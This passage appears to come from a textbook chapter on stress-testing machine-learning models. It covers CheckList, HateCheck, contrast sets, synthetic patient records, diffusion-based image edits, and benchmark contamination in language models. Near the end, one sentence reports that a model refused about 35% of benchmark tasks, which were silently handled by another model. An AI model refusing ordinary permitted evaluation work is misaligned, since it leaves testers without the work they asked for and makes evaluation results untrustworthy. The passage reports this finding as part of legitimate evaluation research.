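New photographs can differ from the old ones in unplanned ways. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that Barbu and colleagues combined two separate tasks, recognising an object and finding it among others, by giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes. ImageNet pictures often show one isolated object, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from clutter and not from the new backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

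The invented company can avoid this problem by photographing a wheelchair user and a walking person at the same randomly chosen spots, from the same distance and in the same light. This takes weeks and requires paid volunteers, and the company can't ask a child to do something dangerous, such as running out from behind a parked car.

### Test sentences from templates

For text, a tester can write the missing cases. Ribeiro and colleagues turned this into a method called CheckList. The tester draws up a grid with a row for each capability, such as negation, names or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. The table gives an example from one test of each type and the rate at which Google's sentiment service failed that test in late 2019.

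| Test type | What the tester specifies | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The correct answer to a simple case | "I didn't love the food." is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | An edit that should leave the answer as it was | Changing "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Which way an edit may move the answer | Adding "You are lame." must not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

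The first example comes from the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Five negations, four verbs and ten nouns would give 200 sentences, and CheckList can use a language model to suggest more words for each gap. The other two types need no correct labels, because they only compare a model's answers before and after an edit, so a tester can run them on any real tweets. To avoid counting trivial changes, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded an invariance failure only if the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Mozumder and colleagues' 2026 driving tests apply the invariance test to images by recolouring cars.

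Ribeiro and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributes. They gave 18 people two hours each to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Participants without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but most of the extra bugs came from the list. The longer lists in the Weaver experiment did not lead to more failing cases, but those sessions were much shorter and the tested model was much stronger.

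CheckList also helped experienced teams. Microsoft already had its own negation benchmark for its sentiment service, but the team responsible for the service still found many previously unknown bugs after a CheckList session of about five hours.

Sentences from one template are near copies, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separately written ones. A test can also expect an answer that the model was never trained to give. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data contained only positive and negative labels.

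### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech detectors and put much more work into choosing what to test. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of it themselves. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to condemn it. Not flagging these people became one of 59 candidate "functionalities", the paper's term for specific behaviours a detector should show.

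The final suite covers 29 functionalities. The team dropped candidates that depend on a conversation or an image, and those on which people disagree about the right answer, such as humour. Eighteen of the functionalities cover forms of hate, including threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, and the researchers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible. They wrote 460 templates and 406 single cases, which produced 3,901 cases. Ten paid annotators then checked the labels, with five judgements per case, and the team discarded 173 cases as a result.

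The table shows failure rates for four detectors. The first two are BERT models trained on different collections of tweets, and the other two are commercial services as they were in the winter of 2020–21.

| Functionality | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Google Jigsaw's Perspective | Two Hat's SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred of a group | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 92.1% |
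| Hate that uses negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | 15.0% | 39.3% | 3.6% | 97.1% |
| Harmless text that negates hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Hate with spaces between the letters | 56.1% | 62.4% | 26.0% | 77.5% |

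The two negation rows need to be read together. Perspective caught almost all the hateful sentences with a negation but also flagged almost all the harmless ones, so it was probably reacting to the hostile words. SiftNinja flagged only 3.8% of the harmless ones, but it also missed 91% of all the hateful cases, so its low rate reflects how rarely it flagged anything.

The templates differ only in the group they name, so they also allow a fair comparison between groups. The first BERT model failed on 65% of the cases about women and on 26–31% for each of the other six groups. The second did worst on cases about disabled people, failing on 63% of them. The models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

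Building HateCheck takes far more work than running a keyword search, and because the suite includes only cases with undisputed labels, it leaves out some of the hardest posts to moderate. A detector could pass every test and still misjudge jokes. Other teams also can't adapt the suite to new languages by translation alone. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages, but had to drop the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. It also had to redesign the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

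### Contrast sets

Template sentences are shorter and plainer than real text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from real test examples instead. Experts list the phenomena that a dataset should cover, draw examples from its test set, and edit each one slightly so that the correct answer changes. In one example, the task is to judge whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. The original sentence correctly describes two dogs face to face, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. In another example, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career.

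A contrast set is a matched set whose edits change the correct answer. Formally, it is a sample from {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, the inputs within a small distance ε of the original x, together with their correct answers y′. In practice, the experts judge by eye what counts as a small change. The edit leaves most of the text unchanged, including any shortcuts in it, so a model that relies on those shortcuts will tend to give the same answer before and after the edit and get one of the two wrong.

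The strictest score is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every member right. A model that is right on 90% of examples, with independent errors, would be consistent on about 66% (0.9⁴) of four-member sets. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets and found that performance on them was up to 25% lower than on the original test sets.

Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can produce 1,000 good cases in about a week, though this varies greatly by task. They advise experts not to look at a model's answers while editing, because the cases would start to reflect that model's quirks. They also advise against leaving this work to programs, because a program that could reliably edit a case so that its correct answer changes would already have to be able to do the task. This objection is somewhat weaker now that language models have improved.

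Some edits change too much at once. The experts rewrote at least four phrases to turn a negative film review into a positive one, so if a model misclassifies the new review, we can't tell which phrase caused the error. The invented company could make pairs with fewer differences by using a camera on a tripod to photograph a street with a wheelchair user in it and again after they have left.

### Synthetic patients

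In 2025, Pias and colleagues applied this kind of editing to medical records on a much larger scale. They trained their hospital models on 17 measurements per patient from two American datasets, MIMIC-III (21,139 records) and eICU (30,681 records). Two other datasets cover five-year survival in 248,751 patients with breast cancer and 205,555 with lung cancer.

To make the synthetic patients with one altered sign, the team took records of stable, healthy survivors and set that sign to every value between the lowest and highest in the data. If the sign stayed in a range described as critical in the medical literature, the expected answer was a high risk of death. In other cases, the team changed two or six signs together, or the scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 (worst) to 15. This gave 177,507 cases, nearly all from five original records.

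For the 12 patients who get steadily worse, the team used gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a healthy record x to increase the model's loss:

x ← x + η · ∂ℓ(f(x), survived)/∂x.

The correct label of the original record is "survived", so each step of size η raises the predicted risk of death. One sign deteriorates in nine of the resulting records, and three signs deteriorate in three others. The table shows how often three models gave a high-risk prediction. The LSTM is a neural network that reads the record hour by hour, and the channel-wise version first processes each sign separately.

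| Synthetic patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Six signs in critical ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models' ranking depends on the test. The channel-wise network did worst with one abnormal sign and best with six. Logistic regression did very badly with six. When all six were too high, it gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy original.

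Logistic regression also has a limitation that more data of the same kind would not remove. Its inputs for each vital sign are summaries such as the mean, minimum and maximum. If a tester raises all the readings by v, these summaries rise by v, and the predicted risk p satisfies log[p/(1 − p)] = c + wv for some constants c and w. The predicted risk can only rise or only fall as v increases, so it cannot be higher for both very slow and very fast breathing than for normal breathing. The neural networks have no such restriction, but the LSTM reacted to both extremes only for systolic blood pressure. A transformer, a newer type of network, was more responsive overall but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

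However, logistic regression did best on the coma scores. It assigned a risk of at least 0.3 to every severe injury. The channel-wise network assigned a risk of 0.01 to a patient with a score of 10 and 0.58 to a less badly injured patient with a score of 12.

The results for the deteriorating patients are less informative because there are only 12 cases, and the team made them using the LSTM's own gradients. This procedure favours changes the LSTM reacts to, which may be why the LSTM did best on these cases. It is also a poor way to find signs that a model ignores, because the gradient for those signs is close to zero.

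Pias and colleagues report that the hospital models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the synthetic cases. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, restates this as a claim that 66% of critical injuries would go unnoticed in hospitals that used the models. The study doesn't support that claim, because few real patients resemble the synthetic ones. By one measure of distance between datasets, the cases with six altered signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set. But ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, since XGBoost and AdaBoost, two models built from decision trees, did well on the original test set and barely reacted to the altered signs.

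#### How doctors checked the cases

Two doctors, both co-authors, reviewed the 12 deteriorating synthetic patients and six others with several altered signs. They estimated each patient's risk of death as a number between 0 and 1, and the team used the doctors' judgement to set the expected answers. The labels for the other 177,489 cases came from published ranges. This division of labour is reasonable for intensive care, where the ranges are well established and doctors' time is scarce.

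The method worked less well for breast cancer. Pias and colleagues changed the tumour's size, its grade (how aggressive the cells look) or the number of lymph nodes containing cancer. They expected the neural network to predict low survival for any tumour of grade 2 or above, but it did so for only 7.4% of the survivors whose records they changed to grade 3. The network may often have been right, because 81% of the patients with grade 3 tumours in the original data (66,121 of 81,749) survived for five years. Across all the breast cancer test cases, its predictions matched the expected answers 48.9% of the time, whereas earlier studies had reported 90% accuracy on actual deaths in the ordinary test data. Doubtful expected answers probably account for part of that gap.

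A directional test would have been fairer here because predicted survival should not improve as a tumour becomes more aggressive. The network did slightly worse by that standard too, with alerts for 7.4% of grade 3 cases and 6.7% of grade 4 cases.

The lymph node results show how a suite's composition can hide a failure. The network raised an alert in 66.4% of the 7,596 cases with affected nodes, but in none of the 816 cases at the two earlier stages. The overall rate looks moderately good because the other 6,780 cases were at the most advanced stage, where the network raised an alert 74.4% of the time.

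#### Resampling and reweighting

Deaths are rare in three of the four datasets, so Pias and colleagues tried to make them count for more in training. They used two resampling methods, SMOTE and AdaSyn, which add artificial examples of the rarer outcome based on existing ones, and reweighting, which increases the penalty for errors on that outcome.

None of these methods helped much. With SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low risks to patients with very fast breathing, high fever or very high blood pressure. AdaSyn improved the model's response to high blood pressure but did poorly on the other tests. Reweighting helped slightly with low blood pressure on eICU but made the same test worse on MIMIC-III. Pias and colleagues point out that these methods can only build on the deaths already in the data, and most of those patients had readings near the middle of the range. Copying or blending their records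 adds little information about extreme readings.

### Matching the method to the concept

| Method | Kind of concept it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing by recorded attribute | One that the records already name and that has enough cases | Patients over 72 |
| Slicing by keyword | One that a word reliably marks, as a first look | Reviews containing "refuse" |
| Automatic slice discovery | One that nobody has thought of but that occurs in the data | Heart-monitor cables on X-rays |
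| Rules over detailed annotations | An object in unusual surroundings | A pedestrian with no crossing or pavement in view |
| New data collection | A visible concept that is missing from the data and safe to stage | Wheelchair users |
| Templates | A rule of language that holds across many wordings | Negation |
| Interviews combined with templates | One where the people affected know the failures best | Quoting hate speech to condemn it |
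| Contrast sets | A small detail that decides the correct answer | "Once" or "before" |
| Editing one value in a record | A measurement with an accepted safe range | Breathing rate |
| Gradient ascent | A gradual change that should at some point trigger an alert | Falling blood pressure |

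## Generating test images of a concept

Some of the most serious concepts on the invented company's list, such as a person lying in the road, are too rare or too dangerous to photograph many times. The company can use an image generator to make many pictures of such scenes from a description, or to vary the few photographs it has. But a generated image may not show what the tester asked for, in which case an apparent failure is not evidence of a problem with the model.

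Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. After step t, the image x₀ has become

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. To make a new picture, a text-to-image model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, while a text description steers the predictions. An image-editing model starts from an existing picture. One common approach finds noise from which the generator would reproduce that picture, then repeats the steps with a changed description, so that most of the picture stays the same.

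### Editing features that should not matter

SeFaR, the 2026 method of Mozumder and colleagues, starts from a requirement with a precondition and a postcondition, such as the rule against accelerating when another vehicle is close in front. The tester collects images on which the model obeys the rule and lists features that are irrelevant to it. If Δ(x, f) is image x with feature f changed, the model should still satisfy

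φₓ(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ φᵧ(N(Δ(x, f))).

The features form trees, which the tester writes as short rules:

- VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
- Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
- Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

Here "or" allows any combination, "xor" allows at most one, and the underscore allows for unlisted features. The tester must leave out any feature the requirement depends on. For example, a rule about passing a stopped school bus no longer applies if the bus is turned into a sedan.

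SeFaR then works in rounds:

1. An image editor changes one feature, at first a broad one such as the vehicle in front, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
2. The program runs the model on each edited image and keeps the images that break the postcondition.
3. A vision-language model compares each of these with its original and describes what changed.
4. The program groups descriptions that mean the same thing, such as "vehicle color" and "car color", and picks out the most common changes.
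5. The next round edits only those, for example the colour alone and then blue alone, and drops or postpones features that caused few failures.

The third step can find features missing from the trees, as it did with teal vehicles. A change that is common among the failures may not cause them, since the editor may make that change often. The narrower rounds help check this by measuring the failure rate of each specific change separately.

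Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving model trained in a simulator, a detector for an experimental NASA rover, and their model for finding big rocks on Mars. For each pairing of a requirement with a feature, they took 100 images on which the model had passed and edited each one ten times, giving 1,000 test cases. The table shows how often the model failed on the edited images.

| Requirement | Edited feature | Failure rate |
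|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | Truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | Background, any change | 63.7% |
| | Lighting only | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Background, any change | 90.3% |
| | Lighting only | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole only | 26.7% |
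| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Do not steer left if a vehicle is close on that side | Background, any change | 85.6% |
| Four other driving requirements | Background, any change | 0% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |
| | Surface elements, any change | 0% |

The detector had to recognise traffic cones and pedestrians in the rover's path. It failed more often after broad changes to the natural or man-made background than after changes to single details.

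Invalid images cannot explain most of the background failures. At the green light, for example, separate classifiers classified 84.3% of the images with an edited background as still satisfying the precondition, but the driving model failed on 63.7%.

The four driving requirements without background failures are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Two require the car to slow down or not to accelerate, and the other two forbid steering right. The three requirements with many failures require acceleration or forbid steering left. A model that reacted to any unfamiliar background by slowing down and drifting slightly left would produce this pattern, since even a tiny drift counts as steering. The model's raw outputs would show whether this happened. The edits may also have made the scenes look less like the simulator, which would be a different problem from sensitivity to a particular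 background.

Because SeFaR starts from images the model handles correctly, its failure rate measures how often an edit makes a correct answer wrong. In an earlier test, the invented detector found only 20 of 50 wheelchair users. SeFaR would start from those 20 and might report few failures, even though the detector misses the other 30. The company should first measure how often the detector finds wheelchair users, then use SeFaR to learn which surroundings or clothes make it miss them.

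### Generating images from the requirement

In SeFaR's predecessor, *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) created new images that satisfy the precondition. They first gave the precondition to a standard text-to-image model, but its street scenes had cars driving the wrong way and the camera at varying heights. They then fine-tuned the text-to-image model separately for each requirement, using the training images that satisfied its precondition. They generated 1,000 new images per requirement, in which everything the precondition did not mention could vary.

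Testing on generated images measures how often the model breaks a rule across many scenes, including ones it would have got wrong from the start, but it does not identify the feature responsible. RBT4DNN found failures for 17 of 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and driving. One requirement was that the car slow down for a red or yellow light, and the driving model broke it very often. The light was far away in the failing images, so a developer might decide to correct the requirement instead of the model.

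The researchers also checked 30 failures of the rule about accelerating at a green light. All 30 were invalid because the images showed a vehicle within ten metres, which the rule's precondition excluded. The generator had been trained on images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead but did not reproduce that distance. After the researchers removed those images from the training data, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and it was also invalid.

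Mozumder and colleagues report that false positives made up less than 11.5% of all generated tests for each requirement they checked by hand. For the green light, the rate was 11.3%, even though every failure they examined was invalid. To judge whether a reported failure is real, a developer needs the share of failures that are invalid.

The method also needs some real images of the concept. About 0.5% of the invented company's training images show a wheelchair user, so the company would have roughly 210 images for fine-tuning. Several requirements in the RBT4DNN study had fewer than 300 images. For people lying in the road, the company would have almost no images to train the generator on.

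### Editing the caption of a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a classifier still gives the right label when other parts of a picture change, and it needs no written requirement. It uses one model to caption a photograph, a language model to change one aspect of the caption, and an image editor to make the same change in the picture. The edit can affect the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style of the picture. One classifier recognised a dog sled behind huskies but not after an edit turned the dogs into schnauzers.

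LANCE tested four ImageNet classifiers on 15 classes for which models are known to rely on the surroundings. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points on the edited images. LANCE did not select images for difficulty, so these figures are averages over all edits that passed its quality checks.

The team also had the generator reproduce the original photographs without edits, and accuracy on these copies stayed within 0.4 points of accuracy on the originals. This control is useful because generated images can differ from photographs in ways that people miss. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a neural network could easily tell the two apart, although many of the generated images were photorealistic.

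Wrong labels may explain part of the drop. When 15 people judged a sample of 50 edited images, they found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If that rate holds for the whole set, wrong labels could account for about four points, nearly all of the smallest drop. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that gives a language model the task and prompts it for details that can change without affecting the answer. The method also uses the edges in the original picture to keep the layout fixed. Human raters judged that more than 99.7% of its ImageNet images kept their label.

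### Searching for the hardest images

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, deliberately search for difficult images. For image classification, their method works as follows:

1. It starts with a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model writes ten variants, each of which adds something to the scene, changes the object's appearance or changes the setting.
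2. A second language model calculates each caption's perplexity, which is higher the less predictable its words are. The program discards captions above a threshold of 80.
3. A text-to-image model draws one picture for each remaining caption. An object detector looks for the dragonfly, and the program discards pictures in which it finds none.
4. A relatively weak classifier, called the surrogate, processes the remaining pictures. The program keeps the one with the highest loss, meaning the one on which the surrogate gives the correct label the lowest probability.
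5. The caption of that picture becomes the starting point for the next round, and the method runs for up to three rounds.

In the paper's example, the dragonfly is in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets and perched on a teacup. The perplexity filter checks whether a caption reads naturally, so a caption can pass even if it describes a scene no one would see.

Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and about 23% on answering questions about images. The table shows the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers after each round, with three generators.

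| Generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0% | 49.5% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3% | 40.5% | 21.3% |

Pictures generated from the plain captions lowered accuracy by at most 1%, so the artificial look of the images is not the main reason for the drop. But the choice of generator matters, as results for SDXL and PixArt-Σ differed by almost 16 points in the first round.

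Sivakumar and colleagues also compared their method with LANCE. To make the comparison fairer, they added the same selection step to LANCE, keeping the edit with the highest surrogate loss. Their method's images were still harder on most of the five image collections after one round, and much harder after three. Three rounds took 1.68 minutes of computing per image, while LANCE's single round took 19.35 minutes.

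Their method therefore finds difficult images faster, but the failures LANCE finds are easier to explain. LANCE changes one aspect of a real photograph, so if the model's answer changes, that edit is the likely cause. Their method generates a new image from each caption, so the object's pose, size and lighting can change along with the intended edit.

Some of the difficult images are probably invalid. The researchers showed people 699 images generated without the detector check, then ran the detector on the same images. It accepted 79 in which people did not see the labelled object, which was at least 13% of all the images it accepted. Selecting images with high loss can make this worse, because a classifier's loss is also likely to be high when the labelled object is missing. Adding a second object can also cause a correct answer to be counted as wrong, as when a classifier answers "teacup"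 for the image of the dragonfly on a teacup.

### Why accuracy on selected images is not a failure rate

Suppose the invented detector misses 5% of wheelchair users in generated street scenes. The company makes ten variants of each scene and keeps the one that is hardest for the detector. If the variants fail independently, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The detector would miss the wheelchair user in 40% of the selected images, although its failure rate on the concept is still 5%. More variants would raise the 40% further, even if the detector stayed the same. Selecting with a surrogate weakens the effect, because different images may be difficult for the surrogate and the detector. The effect remains as long as the two models share some weaknesses, and Sivakumar and colleagues found shared weaknesses among classifiers of very different kinds.

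The same caution applies to counts of failures. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) steers the generator directly towards images on which the tested model fails, and finds 20–100% more relevant failures in a similar time. This increase measures how well the search works, but gives little information about how often the model would fail in use.

Selected images are still a good source of ideas. For all six surrogates, the images selected as hardest often had an added hot-air balloon. To find out whether balloons cause errors, a tester could add one to each image in a fresh set and record the result for every valid image, easy or hard. Comparing the error rate with the rate on the same scenes without a balloon would then give a proper estimate of the balloon's effect in generated scenes of that kind.

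### Removing a collapsed lung from an X-ray

Generated images can also separate a disease from the shortcut that usually accompanies it. To test whether a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, a tester needs X-rays of patients who have a drain but no longer have a pneumothorax. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had only 16 such X-rays in its real test set.

RadEdit uses a diffusion model to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays while keeping the drain. An ordinary text edit tended to remove the drain as well, because the model had learned that the two go together. RadEdit therefore uses two masks. Inside the edit mask, which covers the pneumothorax, the model follows the instruction to show a normal chest. Inside the keep mask, which covers the drain, RadEdit restores the original image after every diffusion step. The rest of the image can change slightly,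 which avoids visible borders. An automatic filter then removed poor edits, leaving 628 images.

The team repeated the test with COVID-19 classifiers. They removed the signs of the disease but kept features that reveal which collection an image came from, such as the markers for the patient's left and right. For each disease they compared a classifier that had probably learned the shortcut with one trained on more suitable data.

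| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained on images where drains signal the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on other data and to outline drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative images from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative images from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

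The more robust classifiers serve as a control. If the edits had left the disease visible or damaged the images, these classifiers should have failed as well. The control is nearly perfect for COVID-19. For pneumothorax, the remaining 12-point drop could come from imperfect edits or some continued reliance on drains. All the edited images are negative, so 17.9% accuracy means the first classifier gave false positives on 82.1% of them. The team did not select images on which the classifier failed, so this is a failure rate for a named concept.

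Adding a disease can cause similar problems. In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), radiologists judged 93% of edited X-rays realistic. But an enlarged heart appeared in at least 35% of the images for each of the other conditions the team requested. A classifier that reported the enlarged heart would be right, even though the tester had not asked for one.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who names the concept | What guards the label | What the number means |
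|---|---|---|---|
| SeFaR | The tester, with additions from a vision-language model | Edits only to features irrelevant to the requirement | How often an edit spoils a correct answer |
| RBT4DNN | The tester, in the requirement | Fine-tuning on images that satisfy the precondition | How often the model breaks the rule in generated scenes |
| LANCE | A language model, within five types of edit | Automatic checks on the caption and the image | The average drop over all accepted edits |
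| Sivakumar and colleagues | A language model, with a surrogate choosing among its ideas | An object detector | Accuracy on images chosen to be hard |
| RadEdit | The tester | Masks and an automatic filter | The false-alarm rate on one combination of features |

RBT4DNN and RadEdit come closest to measuring a failure rate for a concept the company has already chosen. LANCE and the method of Sivakumar and colleagues are better suited to finding weaknesses nobody has thought of. SeFaR can do some of both, within the limits of its starting images.

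All these numbers were measured on generated images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked how well such results match results on real images. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner and used a generator to redraw the test images as if another make had taken them. They then compared the change in each classifier's score with the change on real images from the other scanner. The correlation was 0.93, while sharpening, the best of several simple alterations, reached 0.30. The 0.93 pools two shifts, one that lowered scores and one that raised them, so part of it comes from getting the direction right. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.49.

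On mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. The generated images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but understated its size, especially for one scanner. Stammel and colleagues had also trained the generator on images from the target scanners, although without diagnoses. Their results therefore support using generated images when real ones exist but nobody has labelled them. They give weaker support for generating images of a concept like a person lying in the road, because the company has hardly any real images to train a generator on or to check its results against.

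## Testing general-purpose language models on domain concepts

The invented company could also skip training a detector and send its street images to a general-purpose model with the question "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" Developers train such models mainly to predict the next piece of text in internet documents, often with images as well, and then train them to follow instructions. Nobody trained the model specifically for this task, so there is no task-specific training set from which to hold out data. The company's 9,000 test images would still give a fair estimate of accuracy on similar images, provided that none of the test images had been online. A customer without labelled data can usually rely only on public benchmark scores.

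### Benchmark scores in place of held-out accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, often taken from exams for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people read more into benchmark scores than into held-out accuracy. When a language model does well on a game theory exam, many people conclude that it understands game theory, but nobody concludes that an X-ray classifier understands vision because it does well on its test set. Like held-out accuracy, the exam score only predicts results on more questions from the same source, and customers will ask other questions.

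Even that prediction fails if the model has already seen the questions. Suppose a share c of a benchmark's questions was in the training data. If the model has memorised all the answers to those questions and gets a share p of the others right, it scores c + (1 − c)p. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.6, the model scores 72%, 12 percentage points more than it would on new questions. Outsiders can rarely measure c because they can't search the training data.

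False-belief tests show the effect of such contamination. To test whether a child understands that other people can be wrong, psychologists tell a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, then ask where the owner will look. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews attempts to give such tests to language models. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tasks, which were probably in its training data. It scored about ten points below people on a dataset that other researchers wrote from scratch, and did about as well as six-year-olds on forty other new tasks. Memorisation may have inflated the first result, but it can't explain all of GPT-4's success.

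Editing a known question takes less work than writing a new one. In one classic story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. A 2023 study made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person believed the label. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Those errors came from difficulty with transparency, so counting them as failures on false belief would blame the wrong concept.

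Keeping questions private also prevents contamination, but the tester has to send them to the developer's servers to run the test. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions. On another benchmark, the same model refused about 35% of tasks, which went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The switch was recorded in a separate log, and a tester who overlooked it would credit Claude Opus 4.8's answers to Claude Fable 5.

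### Changes in wording and format

People can word the same question to a language model in many ways. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports how often models changed a diagnosis based on MRI scans after edits that should not matter. Rephrasing the question changed GPT-5.4's answer in 14.0% of cases for one type of scan and 12.5% for another. Reversing the order of the images changed it in 22.1% and 28.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answers somewhat less often, in 8.9% and 12.4% of cases after rephrasing and 10.0% and 13.5% after reversal. A model may also change its answer when the same question is repeated unchanged, so testers should first measure how often that happens.

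*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that one kind of rewording had little effect on average, but on one exam question it broke the link between the name of a diagnostic test and the answer options. Inserted claims did more damage. Versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT all correctly classified a tweet as favourable to vaccination, but misclassified it after the researchers added a claim that played down immunity from vaccines.

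Models sometimes fail a test because of its format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording. Similarly, a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the required form, yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. This is a good reason not to infer from one failed test that a capacity is absent. It is a weaker defence of a product, because a hospital depends on how the model performs in the format the hospital uses.

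### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues question whether exams designed for people can test language models. They argue that these exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

They define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant text into valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of examples such that

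if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A good exam is a keystone set for people. It is also valid for language models if their possible interpretations of a concept, Fₗ, all lie within people's, Fₕ. Otherwise a model can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives some evidence that the two sets differ. It found that models associate abstract concepts with different kinds of experience than people do, and that larger models were not reliably closer to people.

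To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating one that met extra constraints, and editing one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. The table gives the share of these tasks each model got wrong. The paper doubles its classification error rates so that guessing scores 1, but the table gives the undoubled rates.

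| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| **Overall** | **27.5%** | **40%** | **40%** |

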